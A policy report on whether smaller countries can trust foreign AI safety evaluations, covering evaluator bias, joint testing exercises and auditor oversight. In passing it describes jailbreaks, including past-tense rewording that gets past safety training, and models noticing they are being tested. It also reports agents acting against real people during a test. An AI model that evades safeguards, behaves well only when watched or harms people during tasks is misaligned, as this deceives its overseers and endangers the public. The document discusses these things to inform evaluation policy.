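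Local checks can require few resources. Adan and colleagues describe a South African team that benchmarked language models on university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. A Ugandan group used about 20 hours of chip time for a speech-recognition study. But even modest tests take work. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) describes how evaluators in India adapted a standard bias test that did not cover caste. Before testing a model, they rewrote the questions, had people check them, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and devised new measures.

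Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on this kind of work and on resisting misuse, because they can't steer what American and Chinese firms build. That is sensible advice for a small team. But local checks won't show whether a model can help design a pathogen, so they can supplement a foreign report on dangerous capabilities but not replace it.

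### Why full testing is rarely an option

AISI says its testing requires £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing, and access to models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Dias puts initial public funding for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, both much larger countries than Britain.

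*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen even as the price of a given level of AI performance fell sharply. Tests of agents are especially expensive because the agents work through long tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) skipped one combination of model and benchmark because of its expected cost of about $20,000.

Money wouldn't buy access to unreleased models either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that even Britain has no guarantee of access. A poorer country that tried to compel it would risk retaliation. Dias notes that the US threatened tariffs in response to the EU's AI rules, which a country dependent on foreign aid could hardly withstand.

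### What a clean verdict and a warning are worth

Suppose that one in five models has a serious flaw. An honest evaluator flags 90% of the flawed models and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. A lenient evaluator wants the firm to do well, so it flags only 45% of the flawed models and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would be flawed, and the evaluators would sort them like this:

| | Honest evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
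|---|---|---|
| Flawed models it flags | 180 | 90 |
| Sound models it flags | 80 | 16 |
| Flawed models it clears | 20 | 110 |
| Sound models it clears | 720 | 784 |

The honest evaluator clears 740 models, of which 20 are flawed, so its clean verdict lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to about 2.7%. A clean verdict from the lenient evaluator lowers it only to about 12.3%, because 110 of the 894 models it clears are flawed.

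A warning, by contrast, is stronger evidence of a flaw when it comes from a lenient evaluator. The chance of a flaw is 69% (180 in 260) after an honest evaluator's warning and 85% (90 in 106) after a lenient evaluator's. An evaluator that is reluctant to criticise a firm will do so only when the evidence is hard to ignore. A government should therefore give a lenient evaluator's warning more weight than its clearance.

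The advice reverses if the evaluator wants the firm to fail. Suppose an American evaluator were as biased against Chinese models as the lenient evaluator is in favor of the models it tests, flagging 98% of the flawed models and 45% of the sound ones. A model it flagged would have only a 35% chance of being flawed, but a model it cleared would have less than a 1% chance. CAISI's measurements of Chinese models have mostly matched other evaluators' results, so there is little sign that it is this harsh.

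### When a clearance should stop changing the decision

A government's best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that restricting a sound model does 10 units of harm, allowing a flawed one does 30, and allowing a sound model or restricting a flawed one does none.

With no test, allowing every model costs 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average, and restricting every model costs 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the government should allow them. If it follows the lenient evaluator, it allows 110 flawed models per thousand and restricts 16 sound ones. The average loss is

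0.11 × 30 + 0.016 × 10 = 3.46.

Following the honest evaluator reduces the loss to 1.4. With these figures, the lenient evaluator provides more than half the benefit of the honest one.

It looks much worse when a flawed model can do more damage:

| Cost of allowing a flawed model | Best policy without a test | Following the lenient verdict | Following the honest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 (allow) | 3.46 | 1.4 |
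| 60 | 8 (restrict) | 6.76 | 2 |
| 100 | 8 (restrict) | 11.16 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 8 (restrict) | 44.16 | 8.8 |

If allowing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, a government would do better to restrict every model than to follow the lenient verdict. The lenient evaluator clears 894 models, of which 784 are sound and 110 are flawed. Restricting them all would cause a loss of 784 × 10 = 7,840, and allowing them would cause 110 times the loss from one flawed model. The two are equal when a flawed model causes a loss of about 71. Above that, the government should restrict a model even after a clean verdict, so the lenient test no longer changes its decision.

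Reading the report does no harm in itself. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes rational decision-makers worse off on average if they interpret it correctly. The danger is mistaking a lenient evaluator for an honest one. A government that did this would keep acting on clean verdicts until the loss from a flawed model reached 360, the point at which it should stop acting on an honest evaluator's clean verdicts. If the loss were between 71 and 360, the government would be worse off than if it had never seen the test.

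Some biological risks may exceed even 360. For those risks, an honest clearance from a test this accurate isn't enough, and a government would need a more accurate test or some other protection.

Cheap precautions against hacking are worth taking without any test. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which Ghana's banks should fix whatever anyone reports about Kimi K3. Restricting a model in Ghana wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using it, so for hacking, a foreign warning is mainly useful for deciding which expensive defences to build first.

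### What if nobody knows the error rates?

No evaluator publishes figures like 90% and 10%, and none could do so reliably, because today's tests are poor guides to real-world behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, for example, that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get past a model's safety training.

A clean verdict may require many tests. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that fails 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 clean results to bring that chance below 5%. For a model that fails once in 100,000 attempts, the evaluator needs 299,572, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Overlapping tests, like DeepMind's nine, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

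Evaluators also tend to publish scores without judging whether the results are acceptable. Middle powers increasingly require tests, but Schwab and colleagues found that most don't address what it would mean to pass. A Ghanaian official may therefore have to decide whether a score of 32% on a hacking benchmark is a warning, and careful officials could disagree.

A government can still act sensibly with only a rough idea of whether an evaluator is honest or lenient. Suppose a flawed model costs 100 and the chance that the evaluator is honest is *q*. Following its verdict then costs 2.8*q* + 11.16(1 − *q*) on average. When *q* is above about 38%, this is less than 8, the average cost of deciding without the test. If a flawed model costs 30 instead, officials should follow the verdict whether the evaluator is honest or lenient.

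Withholding warnings has much the same effect as leniency. If the honest evaluator kept half its warnings secret and the government treated silence as clearance, the government would allow 110 flawed models per thousand, the same number as if it had followed the lenient evaluator. A government can avoid most of this problem by accepting only an explicit published finding as clearance.

### False reassurance in other fields

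Certificates have given false reassurance before. From 1997 a German company, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality controls of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, which allowed PIP to sell its implants across Europe. TÜV mainly checked procedures and paperwork during pre-announced visits, and PIP's staff hid the cheap industrial silicone before the inspectors came. American inspectors criticised the factory in 2000, but European countries kept relying on the certificate. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants. By then at least 300,000 women in about 65 countries had PIP implants.

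Foreign buyers of Pakistani clothes also relied on certificates. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA approved working conditions at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi after a local subcontractor inspected it. Three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

These disasters show that a bad certificate can hide a danger, but not how often people relax because of one. Trials of medical screening come closer to measuring that, with mixed results. In 2010 Carlijn van der Aalst and colleagues reported that after two years of a Dutch and Belgian trial of lung scans, 14.5% of smokers offered scans had quit, compared with 19.1% of those who weren't. Some smokers may have taken a clear scan as permission to keep smoking. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who hadn't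 replied, and a Danish trial had found almost identical quitting rates in both groups after a year.

With AI, the most likely mistake is to read too much into a narrow test. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "evaluation deception", though it need not be intentional. A model might refuse 99% of harmful requests when each is asked as a single question, but still comply in a long conversation or obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email. If Ghana's payments agency saw only the 99% figure, it could wrongly conclude that its new AI agent was safe from fraudsters.

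### Does relying on foreign tests discourage local ones?

The critic's case for refusing foreign tests rests partly on a long-term harm that the worked example leaves out. A finance minister may reasonably ask why the country should pay for its own testing when London publishes results for free. But if every minister reasons this way, the country never trains people who could notice when those results are wrong.

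The closest evidence from AI testing comes from Adan and colleagues' study of twelve African projects and three joint exercises by the Network. Kenya marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the first exercise for which its role is documented, and designed new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the next. The records don't show that it ran a model in either exercise. Adan and colleagues argue that access without control over priorities and methods can entrench dependence.

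Their study shows that taking part in other countries' tests doesn't automatically teach a country to run its own, but not that it discourages a country from learning how. Kenya's role grew between the two exercises, and Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either. The records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

Skilled people can lose ability when they rely on outside help. In 2025 researchers reported that after experienced doctors at four Polish clinics got used to working with AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. The finding is mainly a warning for countries such as Canada and Japan, which already have AI testing skills to lose.

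Medicine also offers a more encouraging example. The World Health Organization advises drug regulators to use trusted foreign assessments so that their own staff can do work that nobody else will do, such as looking for fake medicines in local markets. Tanzania's and Ghana's regulators both drew on other countries' reviews and still reached the organisation's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, Tanzania's in 2018 and Ghana's in 2020.

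Something similar may be happening in AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, and that several use its free testing software. Schwab and colleagues found that governments were expanding their testing capacity faster than they were imposing duties on developers. Canada plans to expand its institute, and the EU has promised to fund its own evaluation capacity by 2027. This counts against the idea that free foreign results make governments give up on their own testing. It doesn't prove that reliance is harmless, because these are mostly rich places that might have built more without Britain's reports.

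### The case for refusing foreign results

A government that refuses foreign test results avoids basing decisions on tests it can't check. This policy makes most sense for the worst dangers. If a flawed model could cause a catastrophe, the government should restrict it by default, and a passing result from a foreign evaluator can change the outcome only if officials lift the restriction because of it. If they doubt that the evaluator is honest, they are safer keeping the restriction.

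Officials may also fail to discount a foreign clearance even when they know they should. A minister who wants to sign a contract will quote the favourable result and leave out the doubts about who produced it. A private resolution to be sceptical may not protect the government from its own wishful thinking, but a firm rule against accepting foreign clearances does.

Refusing foreign reports could also create an incentive to build something better, since a developer that wanted India's business might then offer testing rights. The government would also keep the habit of deciding for itself. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that a country dependent on foreign models and infrastructure may stay formally sovereign but lose practical control.

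### The case against refusing them

A government that refused every foreign result would ignore warnings as well as clearances. In the worked example, a lenient evaluator's warning is right 85% of the time. If the government ignored that warning to avoid relying on London or Washington, it could entrust its citizens' benefits to an agent that strangers can hijack.

A country that refuses the foreign test would still have no laboratory of its own, so its officials would be left with the developer's own report, local checks or nothing. The developer has a stronger motive for leniency than the foreign institute does. The bargaining argument works for India, but a developer could do without Ghana's business.

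A country can keep control without cutting itself off. Stanford FSI's study of AI sovereignty suggests treating sovereignty as "AI agency", the ability to make choices that serve national interests. It predicts that countries will pursue this by combining secure access to foreign technology with more capacity at home. Reading UK AISI's reports while training a few local testers fits that approach well.

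The case against refusing a foreign test is convincing for warnings, and for clearances when a mistake would be tolerable. Refusal makes sense when a mistaken clearance would be catastrophic and officials have little reason to trust the evaluator. Ghana could pause the payments agent if a foreign institute reports that attackers can hijack it. If the institute reports no problem, Ghana could start a small trial in one district, with a limit on each payment and staff who try to trick the agent in Twi.

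## Can several evaluators together correct for national bias?

Several evaluators can correct for national bias if their interests differ. Two institutes that both want American firms to do well may overlook the same faults, whereas a rival country's institute has a reason to look for them. So far, governments have mostly tested AI models with friendly partners, using shared tools. This has helped them find mistakes in their methods, but it reveals little about favouritism.

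### What a second opinion is worth

The lenient evaluator in the previous section flags 45% of flawed models and 2% of sound ones. If one model in five has a serious flaw, its clean verdict lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 12.3%. Suppose a second evaluator, just as lenient, clears the same model. If the two err independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, the chance falls to

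(0.2 × 0.55²) / (0.2 × 0.55² + 0.8 × 0.98²) ≈ 7.3%.

If the two evaluators always err together, perhaps because they run the same test with the same settings, the second verdict adds no information and the chance stays at 12.3%. Most real pairs probably fall in between. If the second evaluator in effect copied the first one's verdict half the time and tested independently otherwise, the chance would be about 9.9%. A government reading two clean reports can't easily tell which of these cases applies.

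Suppose a rival state's evaluator wants the firm to fail, and flags 95% of flawed models and 50% of sound ones. Its warning raises the chance of a flaw only to 32%, because it flags so many sound models. But its clearance lowers the chance to 2.4%, because even an evaluator motivated to find flaws found none. Four independent lenient evaluators would all have to clear the model to give a government the same reassurance.

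If the lenient evaluator and the rival's evaluator both test every model and err independently, the results look like this:

| Lenient evaluator | Rival's evaluator | Share of all models | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | Clears | 40% | 1.4% |
| Warns | Warns | 9% | 91% |
| Clears | Warns | 50% | 21% |
| Warns | Clears | 1% | 36% |

With the costs used in the previous section, a clearance from one lenient evaluator justifies allowing a model only if the loss from a flawed model would be below about 71. A second clearance from an independent lenient evaluator raises that limit to about 127. If the second clearance comes from the rival instead, the limit rises to about 713. A government therefore gains more from one evaluator with opposite interests than from several friendly ones.

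The drawback is that the lenient evaluator clears a model and the rival warns about it in half of all cases. The chance of a flaw is then 21%, almost the same as before the evaluations, so officials have to look at the reasons behind each verdict.

A rival evaluator must also be competent. If it flagged half of all models whether or not they had flaws, its verdicts would be useless. It also needs access to the models, which an American developer is unlikely to give a Chinese state laboratory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report comes closest to a rival clearing American models, but developers have since replaced the models it covered. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it may share American firms' interest in avoiding strict regulation.

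### What governments have tested together

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested two American models before release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" of Anthropic's model. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, and the model solved 32.5% of them. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and the model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level ones. Neither institute could have caught the other being lenient on hacking, because neither repeated the other's test.

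The two evaluators overlapped more on safeguards. Both attacked the model with jailbreaks and regularly got past its defences, so a state relying on them had two sources for that finding. On biology, one of the gravest dangers, the only public source was the developer's home state, because Britain didn't publish its results.

A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the American challenges within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the easiest British tasks it solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model, and it tied at the next difficulty level. Only the American test made o1 look like a clear advance, but the tasks differed enough to explain this without national bias.

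The partners' interests differed somewhat in both cases, since Washington had a stake in the firms' success and London mainly needed future access.

In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their scores on school mathematics at first differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

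On reading comprehension, the American team spent longer refining its prompts and got a score of 82.7, while the British team got 73.3. Nobody had a motive to distort a reading test, yet this 9.4-point gap is larger than the 5.5 points between CAISI's and Japan's scores for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A 5.5-point difference is therefore very weak evidence of bias.

The United States didn't take part in the Network's next two exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan independently repeated the Chinese and Japanese ones. Institutes then marked the answers in their own languages. France took part, and its state investment bank owns shares in Mistral. The published results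 don't identify which model got which score, so they can't show whether France's evaluators marked Mistral's model more leniently.

The next exercise, on AI agents, kept the models' names secret altogether. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two sets of hacking challenges on two open-weight models, then each varied different settings. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. The choice of challenges mattered most, which is worrying because a biased evaluator can easily control it.

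The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office as contributing "deep technical expertise" to running these tests. Adan and colleagues classify the office's role as running tests that others had designed. Both descriptions can be true, but an evaluator that runs tests designed by others provides only a limited check on its partners' choices.

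Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice* (2026), the guide to automated testing described at the start of this report, in July 2026. Under the guide, evaluators should keep complete logs, record the exact model version and document each change they make. They should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. A second institute could often use those records to tell whether the first had stopped trying too soon. But the guide requires evaluators only to keep the logs, not to show them to other governments. AISI reports that members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

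The same month, Britain and the United States jointly evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi scored 32% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test. It did not achieve full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run.

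This pairing was poorly suited to detecting bias against China. Britain has less to gain than the United States from a weak result for Kimi, but the two are close allies and Moonshot belongs to a rival's AI industry. The institutes also published their results under a joint label, without showing which one ran each test or whether they disagreed. They did credit Kimi with outperforming GLM-5.2 and completing the network attack once, so they weren't simply dismissive. UK AISI planned to test Kimi again once it could download the weights.

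| Joint test | Evaluators | Developers' countries | Did the evaluators' interests differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | US, UK | US | Somewhat, though both had reasons for leniency |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | US | Somewhat, but the tests gave nobody a motive |
| Safeguards in ten languages, 2025 | Nine Network members, not the US | France, US | Yes, but the results hide any effect |
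| Agents, 2025 | Nine Network members, not the US | Not published | Outsiders can't tell |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | UK, US | China | Only slightly |

None of these tests paired an American government evaluator with a Chinese one. The Network's members also do not claim to set aside their national interests. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

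### Sharing records and repeating tests

Sharing raw records has the best evidence behind it. The Llama pilot shows that three honest institutes can get different scores and find the cause once they see one another's logs. Logs would also expose some kinds of leniency, such as marking a dangerous answer as a refusal. An institute can't publish logs in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen, but it could show them to one or two others. Before accepting a British clearance, a relying state could then require, for example, that Singapore's institute read the logs and agree with the decision.

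Repeating a test on an open-weight model is cheap if the evaluator already has the test. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one run through its simulated company network cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Staff and the simulated network cost far more.

Other institutes have mostly rechecked CAISI's work on Chinese models, which can show whether CAISI is too harsh on them. To check whether it is too lenient on American models, they should retest one with open weights, such as gpt-oss. They should also try to get the best performance out of each model, because a second evaluator that made as little effort as the first would confirm its low score. UK AISI acknowledged that it had made no special attempt to do this with the open models it tested, and so had probably underestimated them slightly.

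Seconded staff could see things that logs don't record. A Kenyan engineer who spent a year at UK AISI might notice that colleagues spent three weeks attacking one firm's safeguards and three days on another's. The engineer would also bring useful skills home. But institutes handling secret material would demand confidentiality, so the engineer might learn of a danger and be unable to tell the Kenyan government. A secondment agreement could reduce this problem by letting seconded staff send general warnings home.

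### Private auditors and universities

Private evaluators are an obvious alternative to government ones because they don't answer to a minister. Several American states are encouraging independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 California created a voluntary scheme for designating these organisations, and that Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

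Developers who choose and pay their auditors could recreate the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would separate evaluators' pay from the company being tested. An arbitration authority would settle disputes about access, and a panel of other evaluators would recheck contested findings. Evaluators could also return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer couldn't gain by withholding information. A state that relies on foreign evaluators could adopt the last of these ideas at once by refusing to treat a report with too little evidence as a clearance.

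Foreign governments get little from the rest of the plan. The company and the body overseeing the evaluators would receive the full report, and a relevant regulator or court could see it if the company had to fix something. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, which is normally all that Kenya's government would see.

Private auditors are also subject to national politics, because a government decides who may work as one. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license the organisations that assess large American developers. The department also promotes AI exports, so an auditor whose report embarrassed a favoured firm might worry about losing its licence.

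Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that supervises company auditors, to set standards and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and findings that expire when a model changes. Of the four levels of assurance they describe, the lowest matches the best current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so most auditors added today would still have to rely on what the company tells them.

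Universities already contribute by writing tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench, and researchers at Stanford developed Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that the American institute used to test o1. But academics who test closed models depend on accounts that the developer can cancel, and Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith research. This protection would be of little use to states that rely on foreign evaluators unless it also covered researchers in those states.

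### Conflict-of-interest rules and a duty to warn

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. A government institute could also publish its access terms, its government's contracts with the firms it tests, and a list of the officials who may read or delay a draft. These disclosures would cost very little.

But disclosure alone may not help readers enough. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators discounted the advice too little to make up for this, so their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure. A rule that barred export officials from reading draft reports would therefore be better than a notice that they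 had read them.

Research on AI auditing covers financial conflicts of interest much more than national loyalty. Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts to further research.

A duty to notify relying states would address withholding more directly. Similar duties already exist. After the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed a convention that requires them to notify countries at risk from a radioactive release. Under international health rules, a government must tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Such duties can't force a secretive government to disclose what it knows, and a government that does disclose can suffer for it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa.

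For AI, governments would need to agree in advance on a clear trigger for the duty. For example, an institute might have to warn every Network member within a week if a model completed a specified simulated attack without help. If the institute failed to do so, Kenya would at least have grounds for complaint, which it doesn't have now.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a far more ambitious safeguard. An international agency, perhaps growing out of the Network, would help align national testing rules and check that governments followed them. Countries that complied would get access to advanced AI chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The Network has since moved towards a narrower role. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*,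 it dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and refocused on measurement science, with Britain as coordinator.

### Mistakes that every evaluator shares

Evaluators with different interests can still make the same mistake if they use the same methods. The three evaluators in the agent exercise all used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared, although the United States wasn't taking part. An error in that version could have misled all three. In the fraud and leakage tests, AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Seah and colleagues describe judges that treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Five institutes that relied on such a judge would all be too lenient, whatever their governments wanted.

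The Network's guide could make evaluators more alike because it recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a good way to catch a broken setup, but evaluators may stop looking for problems once their numbers match the company's. Kalkar and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators and developers often share professional circles and ideas about risk, which could create a "monoculture". If an institute in Nairobi hired people from those circles, it might add another country to a joint report without adding much independence.

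Shared access conditions also limit how much additional evaluators can correct. The early version of o1 that the American and British institutes received had trouble using software tools. Both institutes adjusted their setups but warned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. A third institute with the same version would have faced the same problem. The developer's home state can also shut out every foreign tester at once, as the June 2026 export ban did.

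Other interruptions affect only one institute, which is a reason to have several even if none is biased. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its AI agents acted against real people during a test, and that it resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. A state that relied only on Britain would have had to wait for new results from the paused evaluations.

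Models that behave differently during tests are harder to deal with. In the English part of the agent exercise, one model showed awareness of being in a simulation at least twice and another at least five times. One agent made up an identity as asked, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Evaluators following the Network's guide should report such remarks, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. If it behaves well whenever it notices one, five evaluators will all produce reassuring reports. A road test exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which more laboratories with the same rollers wouldn't have caught. The AI equivalent is to keep checking how a model behaves in real use after its release, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

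Finally, a state that relies on several evaluators needs a way to judge their disagreements. The institutes in the Llama pilot could settle theirs because they trusted one another enough to exchange code. American and Chinese evaluators probably wouldn't do that, and no arbitrator has authority over both governments. The state therefore needs a few people of its own who can ask whether the two evaluators tested the same version, with the same filters and the same number of attempts. If those details explain the gap, bias may not be the cause. If they don't, officials can ask both sides for their logs and give less weight to whichever refuses without a good reason. If both refuse, the government should treat the model as untested.
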